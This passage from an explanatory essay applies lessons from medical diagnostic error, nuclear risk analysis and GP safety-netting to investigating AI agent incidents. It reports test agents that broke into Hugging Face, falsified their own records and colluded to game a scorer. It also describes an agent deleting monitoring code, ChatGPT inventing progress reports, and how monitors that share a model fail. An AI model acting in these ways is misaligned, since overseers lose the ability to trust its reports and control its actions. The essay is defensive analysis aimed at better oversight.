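Hindsight is also a problem, because the reviewers knew that every diagnosis was wrong. PSNet's *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, a commentary on one such case, warns of this bias and of outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. In a 2017 experiment by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, doctors with a special interest in diagnostic error read case histories whose endings varied. They identified about twice as many biases when the ending showed that the diagnosis was wrong, and they seldom agreed on which ones. Some of what reviewers call premature closure may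 therefore be ordinary reasoning that happened to fail. A company reviewing its old AI incident reports could reduce this problem by hiding the outcomes from the reviewers.

More recent studies start from patients instead of known errors. According to *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, earlier estimates of the diagnostic error rate in hospital patients range from 5% to 23%, and most cover high-risk groups. One of these studies, by Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024), reviewed 2,428 patients at 29 American teaching hospitals who had died or moved to intensive care. It found diagnostic errors in 23% of them, and errors contributed to about one death in 15. The errors were most strongly linked to problems with assessing the patient and with ordering and interpreting tests. A 2024 review of general medical patients at one Boston hospital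 estimated that about 7% had harmful diagnostic errors.

### What trials of the countermeasures found

The usual advice to a doctor who may be settling on a diagnosis too early is to take a diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause to reconsider. In a 2014 trial with about 200 junior doctors in Canada, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told one group to diagnose written cases quickly and the other to be thorough and reflective. The reflective group took about 20 seconds longer per case, and both groups diagnosed about 45% of the cases correctly.

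Teaching people to ask "what else could it be?" has not worked well. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students to keep looking after finding one problem, then gave them and a group of untrained students cases that contained a second. About half of each group looked for it.

Deliberate reflection turns the same question into a written procedure. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis, the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. The doctor then assumes that this diagnosis is wrong, lists alternatives, and does the same for each. In trials by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, the procedure made junior doctors more accurate on difficult cases but not on simple ones. It also corrected errors the doctors made because they had recently seen a similar-looking disease. But a 2018 trial with medical students in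 Ireland found no benefit from guided reflection.

Ely, Graber and Croskerry argue for checklists, because doctors are most likely to be overconfident when a case feels familiar. A general checklist would make doctors pause and reflect, and a specific one would list the diagnoses they must not miss. Ely and another colleague later ran a trial with 14 doctors and 100 patients, in which half of the doctors read a list of possible diagnoses aloud with each patient. Their average error rate was 11%, compared with 18% for the other doctors. There were only 17 errors in total, so chance could easily have produced this difference, but the trial was also too small to rule out a real benefit.

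Ely (2012) calls diagnosis "lonely work" in *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, because a single doctor often does it. The largest measured improvement comes from adding people. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) pooled the answers of about 2,000 doctors and medical students to written cases on a website, where nobody saw anyone else's answer before giving their own. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and the combined answers of nine people were right 85.6% of the time.

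A second opinion also doesn't help if the first doctor ignores it. In a 2024 American trial, 50 doctors worked on difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

The simplest measure is to write "provisional" beside a diagnosis, but there seems to be no good trial of it. The label should make it easier for the next doctor to question the diagnosis. But Pearson's remark that people forget their conditions when they come to the answer suggests that they will soon drop the word. An investigator who calls a finding provisional should do so in the headline as well as in the body of the report, so that busy managers will see it.

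In 2022 Justine Staal and colleagues pooled the trials of reasoning aids like these and found a small average improvement. Norman and others think the improvement is small because most diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge, which a reminder to think harder cannot fill. This may only appear to contradict the finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon. A doctor who never learned that a torn aorta can cause back pain will stop at "strained muscle", and a reviewer may record the error as premature closure rather than faulty knowledge. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also lists premature closure among the most common errors, and mentions that it might result from a lack of skill, such as in reading scans.

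In a 2020 study by Mamede's group, junior doctors who had studied the features that distinguish similar diseases were less likely, a week later, to be misled by a case they had just seen. Experiments may also fail to confirm causes of error that seem obvious in hindsight. For example, the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found that interruptions, a plausible cause of error on a busy ward, did no measurable harm.

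None of these trials involved people investigating AI systems. If the results carry over, a reminder to keep an open mind will do little to help a team investigating an agent's behaviour. The team would gain more from knowing the published cases, such as those of models mistaking a surprising document for an instruction. Barnett's result is another reason for colleagues to write their lists separately.

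### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success.

OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation of the attack on July 21, a day after linking it to its own models. It called its findings preliminary but wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. On this account, they broke in to get the solutions.

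Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came to a different view. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that, about two days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked.

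The evidence for this was the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
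| Exploring because there was a chance to | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to pick one main reason for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the tags in detail, and that the two main reasons were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan and only hoped to find something useful.

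The model that did the tagging, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had described something harmful in innocuous terms, and the tagging model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators could not rule out that the tagging model had misled them on purpose. They also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they could not test whether it would lose interest in the attack if told that the scorer did not read transcripts.

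Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary for Redwood Research under the same title, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason. The summary covers the same investigation, so it should not count as a second finding.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on August 26, the same day as the METR and Redwood report. It still describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks, which it classes as reward hacking, and it gives no level of confidence for this. It gives more detail about the causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the discussions. OpenAI also reviewed the model's training and found that cheating and probing of this kind had become more common as training went on, partly because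 it had been rewarded. OpenAI describes the incident as an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

The two accounts agree that the agents wanted a passing score and broke rules to get one. In the small sample that Wijk and colleagues scanned for this, agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

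The disagreement over solutions and scorers affects which remedy would work. Locking the solutions away would stop an agent that wanted to copy them but do little about one that wanted to fool the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks should help in either case. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she too had assumed the agents were after the answer keys, and lists this among five things she had wrong before she saw the evidence.

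### Closing in either direction

Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had chances to ask why agents were behaving oddly. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. About a week later they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they fixed the weakness. Testing resumed on July 7, four days before the break-in. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The fix addressed how the agents had got in, but not why so many of them were trying to.

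Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports this as a failure to act on several warnings. That may be fair, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But the judgement was made in hindsight, like those of the hospital reviewers, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts came to nothing.

Someone who started from the outcome could have settled just as early on a sinister explanation, that the agents were trying to escape human control. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company together, and many were trying to falsify records of their own actions. However, the investigators' scans found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. The falsified records were meant for the scorer, and OpenAI's review found the same pattern. People made a similar mistake when they attributed the resistance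 to shutdown in Palisade's experiments to self-preservation.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their scans could have missed stronger cases. Cotra, speaking only for herself, finds the incident far more alarming than the cheating six months earlier. She thinks the agents could easily have turned the same methods on human investigators. A commenter on her post suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that hiding information helped them do so. The investigation could not settle this, because its agreed scope left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

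### The cost of never closing

Doctors can also harm patients by testing until nothing is left to rule out. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each false alarm can lead to more tests or unnecessary treatment.

Around 1998, American hospitals began using a more sensitive scan for blood clots in the lung, a must-not-miss diagnosis. Renda Wiener and colleagues (2011) found that by 2006 the recorded rate of these clots had risen by 81%, while the death rate from them had hardly changed. Complications that probably came from the anti-clotting drugs rose by 71%. The scans had presumably found many small clots that would have done no harm.

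Running 20 tests for a hidden goal also makes a false alarm more likely, and each false alarm takes time to explain. The METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 of computing credits in its six days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

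Delay can also suit a company that doesn't want to change anything, since it can say the investigation is still going on. In this case, OpenAI didn't need to know the agents' motives to tighten its infrastructure, which it had done by July 21, more than a month before either report on those motives came out.

### Conditions that someone else can check

Feeling certain is a poor reason to stop investigating, because the doctors in the error studies presumably felt certain too. Meeting conditions that another person can verify is a better reason.

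The easiest stopping condition to check is that no remaining test could change what the company does. Suppose the company will restrict an agent if the probability of a concealed aim is above 5%, and the current estimate is 8%. A reassuring result on one test would be 0.7 times as likely if the aim exists as if it does not. That result would lower the estimate to 5.7%, and an alarming result would raise it, so the agent stays restricted either way. If this is the only test left, it can wait. If there are more, the investigator should consider them together. Three independent reassuring results of the same strength would lower the estimate to 2.9%, which would lift the restriction, so the tests may be worth running as a set even if none could change the decision alone.

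When to stop investigating depends on the decision the investigation will inform. OpenAI had to secure its systems whatever the Hugging Face agents' motive was, so no test of motive could have changed that decision. The choice between hiding solutions and rewriting the scoring rules does depend on the motive, so an investigator advising on it would have had to continue.

Another condition is that the finding accounts for every observation. Here the written format of deliberate reflection is useful, as it puts the awkward facts on the page. For the Hugging Face agents it might look like this:

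| Observation | "They wanted the solutions" | "They wanted to learn about the scorer" |
|---|---|---|
| They attacked after they had found a way to produce any flag | Not explained, unless they also wanted a legitimate method | Explained, because they thought the scorer would reject the flag |
| 89 of 100 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts | Explained | Partly explained, because transcripts might show how the scorer worked |
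| Many tried to falsify their own records | Not explained | Explained |
| Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for other agents | Not explained | Not explained |

The first row was enough to cast doubt on OpenAI's account of July 21 once people knew about it. The last row is a problem for both explanations. OpenAI suggests that the agents learned to cooperate by training with an official collaboration tool, and that the habit carried over. This is plausible, but it is a separate explanation and needs its own test.

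A table like this covers only the observations that the investigators have. At first OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a selected set of transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. By the second visit they had about 285. To check this set, they drew 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other. Fifteen were about the attack, and they could trace only three to agents in the set. A larger check by OpenAI traced about a quarter. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and the enlarged collection accounted for well over 95% of the messages. The investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their records. Any team can run the same kind of check by sampling the incident at random and counting how much of the sample its evidence covers.

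The last condition is that someone outside the team has tried to extend the list of explanations. The outsider should see the evidence before the team's conclusions and write down candidates without help. If the new candidates are all improbable or would lead to the same action, the team can stop. If the outsider thinks of a serious one within an hour, the team stopped looking too soon. A language model can add to the list, but it should not be the only outsider. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which is a form of premature closure, and a team that relied on it alone might never consider another explanation.

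## Acting on an uncertain cause and keeping the case open

After an investigation, a company usually has to decide what to do about the agent knowing only how probable each cause is. Doctors make similar decisions daily. According to *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, most primary care consultations end without a definite diagnosis. Doctors have a formula for how probable a disease must be before they treat it, and a routine for telling patients what would show that the diagnosis was wrong.

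### How probable a cause must be

The formula comes from two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in 1975. Treatment does some good, B, to a patient who has the disease, and some harm, H, to a patient who doesn't. If p is the probability of the disease, treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

p > H ÷ (H + B)

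The right-hand side of the second line is the treatment threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme cases. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain of cancer before starting it.

A company that restricts an agent whenever the probability of a concealed aim is above 5% is treating a missed aim as 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless agent, since 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%. A company that waits for 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Writing the ratio down helps because two managers who disagree about restricting an agent may agree about the probability and differ only about how bad each mistake would be.

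Pauker and Kassirer added tests to the calculation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A test is worth doing only between two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

Suppose a company's treatment threshold is 5%, and its test detects 75% of concealed aims and raises a false alarm for 20% of ordinary models. If the probability of a concealed aim before testing is below 1.4%, even an alarm would leave that probability under 5%. If it is above 14.4%, even a clean result would leave it over 5%. The test can change the decision only when the initial probability is between those figures, and the range in which the test is worth running is narrower if it is expensive or risky.

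The calculation also depends on choosing the right probability. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a trial of an anticoagulant in patients who had already had a blood clot. Another clot formed in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of 81%, but the drug increased the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Putting these figures into the usual formula gives a treatment threshold of 83%, which no doctor follows. The error is counting the risk of another clot twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treating it.

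These patients certainly had the condition, so the useful thing to estimate was their risk of another clot. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worthwhile when that risk is above 4.8% ÷ 0.81 = 5.9%. If a bleed is three quarters as bad as a clot, which is roughly how patients see it, the threshold is 4.4%.

A company investigating deleted monitoring code is in a similar position, because it knows that the deletion happened. It can estimate how likely another deletion is without first determining the motive. The motive still matters, because an agent that wants to escape monitoring may do something worse than delete code again. But if the company's estimate of the benefit of acting already allows for the chance that a scheming agent would never act again, it shouldn't also lower the probability of scheming for that reason.

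Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that doctors often act above or below the calculated threshold and that few use the formula at the bedside. Companies will probably be no more consistent, particularly if they choose a threshold after seeing the results.

### Including the residual

The formula assumes that the patient either has the disease or doesn't, but an AI investigator also has a residual of unlisted causes, and nobody knows how much of it consists of causes that the proposed action would help with. The investigator can still bound the probability that restricting the agent is justified. The lower bound assumes that no unlisted cause would justify it, so it is the total probability of the listed causes that would. The upper bound assumes that every unlisted cause would justify it, so it adds the whole residual.

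The agent that copied a customer database stopped when the investigator clarified its instructions. Depending on what the residual predicted, the probability of a concealed aim was then either 11%, with 5% in the residual, or 7%, with 34% in the residual. Assuming that a misread instruction would not call for a restriction, the probability that a restriction would help is between 7% and 41%. Whatever the residual contains, a company should restrict the agent if its threshold is 5% and should not if its threshold is 50%.

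If a company's threshold for restricting the agent is 20%, it should not do so in the case with the smaller residual, where the total is only 16%. In the other case, it can't decide until it estimates how much of the 34-point residual belongs to causes that a restriction would help with. It should restrict the agent if that share is more than 13 points, or 38% of the residual. The share is still hard to estimate, but this is a narrower question than what else the cause could be.

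These limits assume that an unlisted cause would do as much damage as the concealed aim. It could do more, which would raise B and lower the threshold, so the company should repeat the calculation with a higher B. If the residual is very large, the limits will be too far apart to help, and the company needs a policy that doesn't depend on them.

### Causes missing from a reactor's risk model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has such a policy. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets it out for the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) that power companies submit when they want to change how a plant runs. The guide calls uncertainty about risks the assessment leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and it separates gaps the analysts know about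 from those they don't.

Analysts may know that a model omits earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. They may have lacked the money to include these, or they may have left out something else, such as the effects of a badly run organisation, because there is no agreed way to model it. The company can then extend the model, narrow its request so that the gap no longer matters (for example, by excluding equipment used during a shutdown), or use a bounding analysis to show that the gap is too small to affect the decision.

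A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome. For fires in one room, the analyst might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If the risk is still negligible, a detailed model of those fires is unnecessary. But the analysis has to cover the full range of possibilities. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who considers only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across. This does not give a bound, because a smaller or larger break could be worse. Similarly, an investigator who considers only the worst version of the goal "escape monitoring" has not bounded what an AI with an unlisted goal might do.

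The guide also lets an analyst leave out any sequence of events that contributes less than 1% of the risk from a given hazard, as long as everything left out adds up to less than 5%. Without the second limit, an analyst could split a serious accident into dozens of variants and drop each one for being too small. The rule is also useful for lists of candidate explanations, because the way people divide a list affects how probable each entry looks. An investigator who drops improbable candidates could add up their probabilities and return the total to the residual.

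Bounding works only for gaps that somebody has noticed. Drouin and colleagues say plainly that no analysis can address failures nobody knows about. The NRC expects its decisions to meet five principles, and only one of them, an acceptable effect on risk, depends mainly on the calculated figure. Another is compliance with existing regulations. The guide relies on the other three to cover unknown causes:

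- Defence in depth means having several separate protections, so that an accident requires all of them to fail.
- A safety margin is the difference between what a part can withstand and what the plant expects it to face.
- Monitoring means watching how the plant performs after the change, with measures that would reveal a problem early enough to correct it.

NASA uses margin ratios to estimate unknown and underestimated risks, while the NRC asks for protection that doesn't depend on such an estimate. The NRC does review more strictly as the calculated risk approaches the limit. If the risk is about a tenth of the limit, the staff would not normally audit the model. They still check that monitoring would catch a decline in time, because a low calculated risk is no evidence about causes the calculation leaves out.

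The earlier risk study did not include the confusing instruments that operators faced in the accident at Three Mile Island, in which about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building still kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside, because it was meant to contain any large release, whatever the cause.

### Layers that share a weakness

Several layers of protection help much less if the same thing can defeat all of them. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, many of which stood in basements.

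Drouin and colleagues warn that failures that seem independent can share a cause. Parts of the same type may fail together in an earthquake, and systems that look separate may draw water through the same pipe. The same applies to human error. If an accident requires three mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in a billion, but one operator who falls ill could make all three. The guide therefore suggests a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for the combination, unless a detailed study of how the errors depend on each other justifies a lower figure.

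Even a small overlap in what two layers miss can let many more harmful commands through. If a filter and a monitoring program each miss 1 in 100 of an agent's harmful commands, and their misses are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of each layer's misses are instead of a kind that defeats both, such as a command hidden inside a long script, about 1 in 900 gets through, eleven times as many.

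AI companies are likely to have overlaps of this kind, because they often use language models to monitor other language models. For instance, the model that tagged the Hugging Face transcripts for METR and Redwood Research had also powered some of the attacking agents. Adding a second monitor built on the same model would give little extra protection. A file permission that stops the agent from changing the monitor is a better second layer, since it works whether or not anyone understands the agent's reasoning.

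### Safety-netting in general practice

A general practitioner (GP) can't protect a patient at home with layers of equipment, but can tell the patient what to watch for. The British GP Roger Neighbour named this "safety-netting" in 1987. He advised doctors to ask themselves three questions after reaching a working diagnosis: What do I expect to happen if I am right? How will I know if I am wrong? What would I do then?

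Good safety-netting advice specifies a symptom, a time and an action. "If it's not better in two weeks, please come back" is more useful than "come back if you're worried", because the patient can tell when the condition has been met. Giving this advice also helps prevent premature closure, because the doctor has to imagine being wrong before the patient leaves.

Researchers have recorded consultations to see how often safety netting happens. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) covers 318 face-to-face consultations with 23 GPs in the west of England. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) covers 96 telephone calls.

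| | Face to face (2019) | By telephone (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with safety-netting advice | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Medical problems with such advice | 46.3% | 43.4% |
| Pieces of advice with no time given | 77.7% | 64.5% |
| Pieces of advice that were only generic | 52.8% | 35.5% |
| Where GPs gave advice, share with a note of it in the records | 45.0% of problems | 58.2% of problems |

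GPs in the face-to-face study recorded 83.3% of the follow-up appointments and tests they planned, so they wrote down what they would do much more reliably than what would show them to be wrong. One GP gave safety-netting advice for 18% of problems and another for 90%. Both studies found that younger GPs were more likely to give this advice.

In the telephone study, 69% of patients who had received advice about what to do if they got worse remembered it. But 37% of those who had received none thought they had, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Only four of the 96 calls led to anything in writing.

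Doctors also tend not to explain why a patient should come back. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, most clinicians who responded to written cases told the patient when to return but did not say that the diagnosis might be wrong. A patient who hears only "come back if the pain gets worse" may assume that worse pain is part of the illness already diagnosed.

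It is much less clear whether safety-netting prevents harm. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* reports a lack of evidence about its effect on patients' safety, and adds that people may consider it unethical to run a trial that withholds this advice from some patients. Later work has tested ways to improve safety-netting, including *‘ThinkCancer!’*, a package of training and planning for whole GP practices, but its randomised trial was designed to find out whether a larger one would be practical.

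*The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 British patients whose cancer was discovered in an emergency. In the preceding weeks and months, 41% of them had seen a GP at least three times. Some of those cancers may have been impossible to recognise earlier. But when a patient returns for the third time with the same symptom, anyone who connects the visits has information that wasn't available at the first.

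### How unexplained cases become new categories

Connecting cases is harder when they involve different patients and doctors. In 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) was the country's only supplier of pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia that mostly affected people whose immune systems were damaged by cancer or transplant drugs. Doctors had to explain why their patient needed it. Sandra Ford, who handled the requests, noticed that several were for young men with no known reason to have a weak immune system, and she told her supervisor in April.

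In June the CDC published a report from doctors in Los Angeles who had independently noticed five such patients. More cases followed, and in 1982 the CDC defined a new condition, AIDS. The definition was partly residual, since it covered certain diseases in people with "no known cause for diminished resistance" to them. Researchers identified the virus in 1983, and a blood test became available in 1985.

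Ford's records did not reveal the cause, and the Los Angeles doctors might have raised the alarm without her. But each request would have meant little to the doctor who sent it. The pattern was visible at the CDC because doctors sent all the requests there and gave a reason for each, and Ford, who handled them, knew the usual reasons.

Residual categories can also grow because the named categories are too narrow. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual listed two main eating disorders, anorexia and bulimia, and a third entry, "eating disorder not otherwise specified", for cases that fit neither. Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn (2005) pooled studies of outpatients and found that about 60% of people with an eating disorder had the third diagnosis. Many of them narrowly missed the criteria for anorexia or bulimia. For example, a woman could have every other feature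 of anorexia but still have periods.

The label also made these illnesses sound milder than they were. Scott Crow and colleagues (2009) traced 1,885 people who had attended an eating disorder clinic and found that 5.2% of those with the unspecified diagnosis had died, compared with 4.0% of those with anorexia and 3.9% of those with bulimia. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that patients who fit no category are less ill.

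The 2013 edition removed the requirement about periods, halved the frequency of bingeing and purging needed for a diagnosis of bulimia, and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. It also divided the remaining patients by whether their doctor could say why they did not fit a named diagnosis. Residual diagnoses became less common but did not disappear.

Unexplained AI incidents can accumulate for the same two reasons. They may share a cause that nobody has identified, as with the requests for pentamidine, or the company's definitions of known causes may be too strict. For example, if a company counts an incident as a misread instruction only when the model repeats the misreading in a separate question, incidents in which a model misreads things only in the middle of a long task will end up in the residual. An analyst who finds that most of the residual incidents narrowly miss one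 definition should change that definition before looking for a new goal.

### Fixes that work under several explanations

A company can often protect itself without waiting for a new category. Some fixes for the deleted monitoring code depend on the cause, and others do not:

| Fix | If the agent misread an instruction | If it wanted to escape monitoring | If the cause is unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
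| Rewrite the clean-up instruction | Probably works | Probably fails | Unknown |
| Make users approve destructive commands | Works if users pay attention | The agent may find a way around it | Unknown |
| Run the monitor on a machine that the agent can't change | Works | Protects the monitor, though the agent may try something else | Protects the monitor |
| Take the agent off tasks where an unmonitored error could do serious harm | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

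The last two correspond to defence in depth and to narrowing the request to the NRC. They act on what the agent can do, so they work without a diagnosis. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened its infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack, before anyone had settled what the agents wanted.

These fixes can make the agent less useful by limiting its permissions, even if the cause was a badly worded instruction. They may also hide evidence about the cause. Once the agent can't touch the monitor, the company will see no more deletions, whether or not the agent would still delete the code if it could. Recording the agent's failed attempts to change the monitor would preserve some of that evidence.

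The company shouldn't treat the success of a fix chosen this way as evidence for any particular cause. The monitor on a separate machine would keep working under every explanation in the table, so its success doesn't make any of them more probable.

### Triggers written in advance

Companies often say they will "continue to monitor" a problem, but this is as vague as a GP saying "any problems, let me know". A trigger should state what observation would reopen the case, over what period, and what will happen then, as specific safety-netting advice does. Someone has to write it before the data arrive, because otherwise the people who closed the case will be deciding whether each new incident is important enough to show that they were wrong.

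Investigators can use their explanation to decide what to watch for. Suppose they concluded that the agent had misread a clean-up instruction, and the company rewrote it. If they were right, the agent should now delete monitoring code only at the background rate, which was 1 in 10,000 sessions in earlier runs. That would be about two deletions in a month with 20,000 sessions. The company could decide to reopen the case if there are six or more, which would happen only 1.7% of the time at the background rate.

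If the rewrite had made no difference and the agent still deleted the code in 1 session in 1,000, there would be about 20 deletions in a month, which would almost certainly set off the trigger. But if an unlisted cause were producing deletions at a total rate of 1 in 4,000 sessions, the chance of six or more in a month would be only 38%. A second trigger that counts deletions over a longer period would be more likely to catch such a cause.

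Counting repeats of the original behaviour is not enough, because if the explanation is wrong, the agent may behave differently next time. If the agent did have a concealed aim, it might turn off a log instead of deleting a monitor. The safety net should therefore cover any behaviour the rejected explanations predict, such as attempts to limit what reviewers see. One serious event of that kind should be enough to reopen the case, just as a doctor would investigate the first time a patient coughed up blood.

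The trigger also needs an owner and a date. A GP relies on the patient to act on advice, and the patient has an obvious interest in doing so. Nobody has quite the same interest in reopening a company's closed investigation, and the people who know about the trigger may have moved to other work by the time it is met.

### A register of unexplained behaviour

A register of incidents would let an AI company do what Ford did with the pentamidine requests. Each entry would describe an incident without assuming a motive. It would record the model version, the circumstances, which candidate causes the investigators had ruled out and by what test, and the probability they left for causes not on their list. Incidents where that probability is low belong in the register too, since some of their explanations will turn out to be wrong.

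The most useful thing a register could reveal is a feature shared by several incidents with large residuals. If eight unexplained incidents all happened after an agent read a document about its own training, the residual may include a specific cause worth listing as a candidate. An analyst who checks dozens of features will find some coincidences, so the next step is to test the pattern on new runs.

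Incidents get into a register only if somebody notices them. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method for finding failures in ordinary use that nobody had thought to look for. The method assumes that people react when a chatbot fails them, even if they don't realise what went wrong. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings permit it and looks for those in which the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything to cause the change, and quotes its evidence. The system groups the problems it finds into themes.

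Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT kept insisting on details of a different one. In another, it promised to work in the background and invented progress reports for hours before admitting it couldn't. In a third, a user asked for a spreadsheet command to delete some data, and ChatGPT gave one that erased entire rows.

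As a check, the system compared three generations of ChatGPT's models and found differences that users and OpenAI's own tests had already identified. On a separate set of labelled examples, newer models were better than older ones at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan concludes that such oversight will improve as models become more capable.

The method has an advantage over a fixed list of tests because the search begins with the effect on the user rather than a suspected cause. One of the examples seems to have fallen outside the Model Spec. A user in apparent distress asked for help with messages pleading for money, and the system recognised the pattern of a romance scam. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate, since the system had flagged the conversation only because the user seemed upset. Most of the other examples broke existing rules, so there the method mainly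 found unexpected instances of known types of failure.

Searching only the conversations that worsened the user's mood can also miss many violations. Suppose 100,000 of a million conversations worsen the user's mood, and the model breaks the rules in 4% of those and 2% of the rest. The search would cover 4,000 violations and miss the other 18,000. The missed violations include every case in which the model did something wrong and the user was pleased, as one would expect from flattery or a well-hidden aim. The search also can't cover an agent that works alone for hours, because there is no user whose mood could change.

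The checks have a similar limit, because agreement with known differences between models shows only that the system can find problems people have already found. The labelled examples also contained more problems than real conversations do, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use. The method can still be a useful source of entries for a register, but a company can't treat a small number of discoveries as evidence that few problems remain.

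### When the model changes

A finding about an AI system applies to the version that the investigators tested. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may have different training data, rewards and habits. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and had a less friendly tone, so an explanation of an odd conversation with one might not hold for the other.

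Nuclear engineers face a milder form of this problem. The NRC expects a plant's risk model to describe the plant as built and as now run, and Drouin and colleagues allow analysts to discard old failure records that no longer reflect current design or practice, if they can justify doing so. But changing a valve leaves most of a reactor as it was, and engineers can trace which parts of the risk model the change affects. Nobody can trace the effects of a round of training in this way, and it may alter any of an AI system's behaviour.

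The old finding is still evidence about the new version. Suppose investigators had raised their estimate that a misread instruction was the cause from 50% to 84%, and think there is a 70% chance that the new version behaves as it does for the same reasons. If it doesn't, their estimate returns to 50%. Their overall estimate for the new version should be 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 74%. The 70% is a judgement, which they could soon improve by rerunning a few of the most informative tests.

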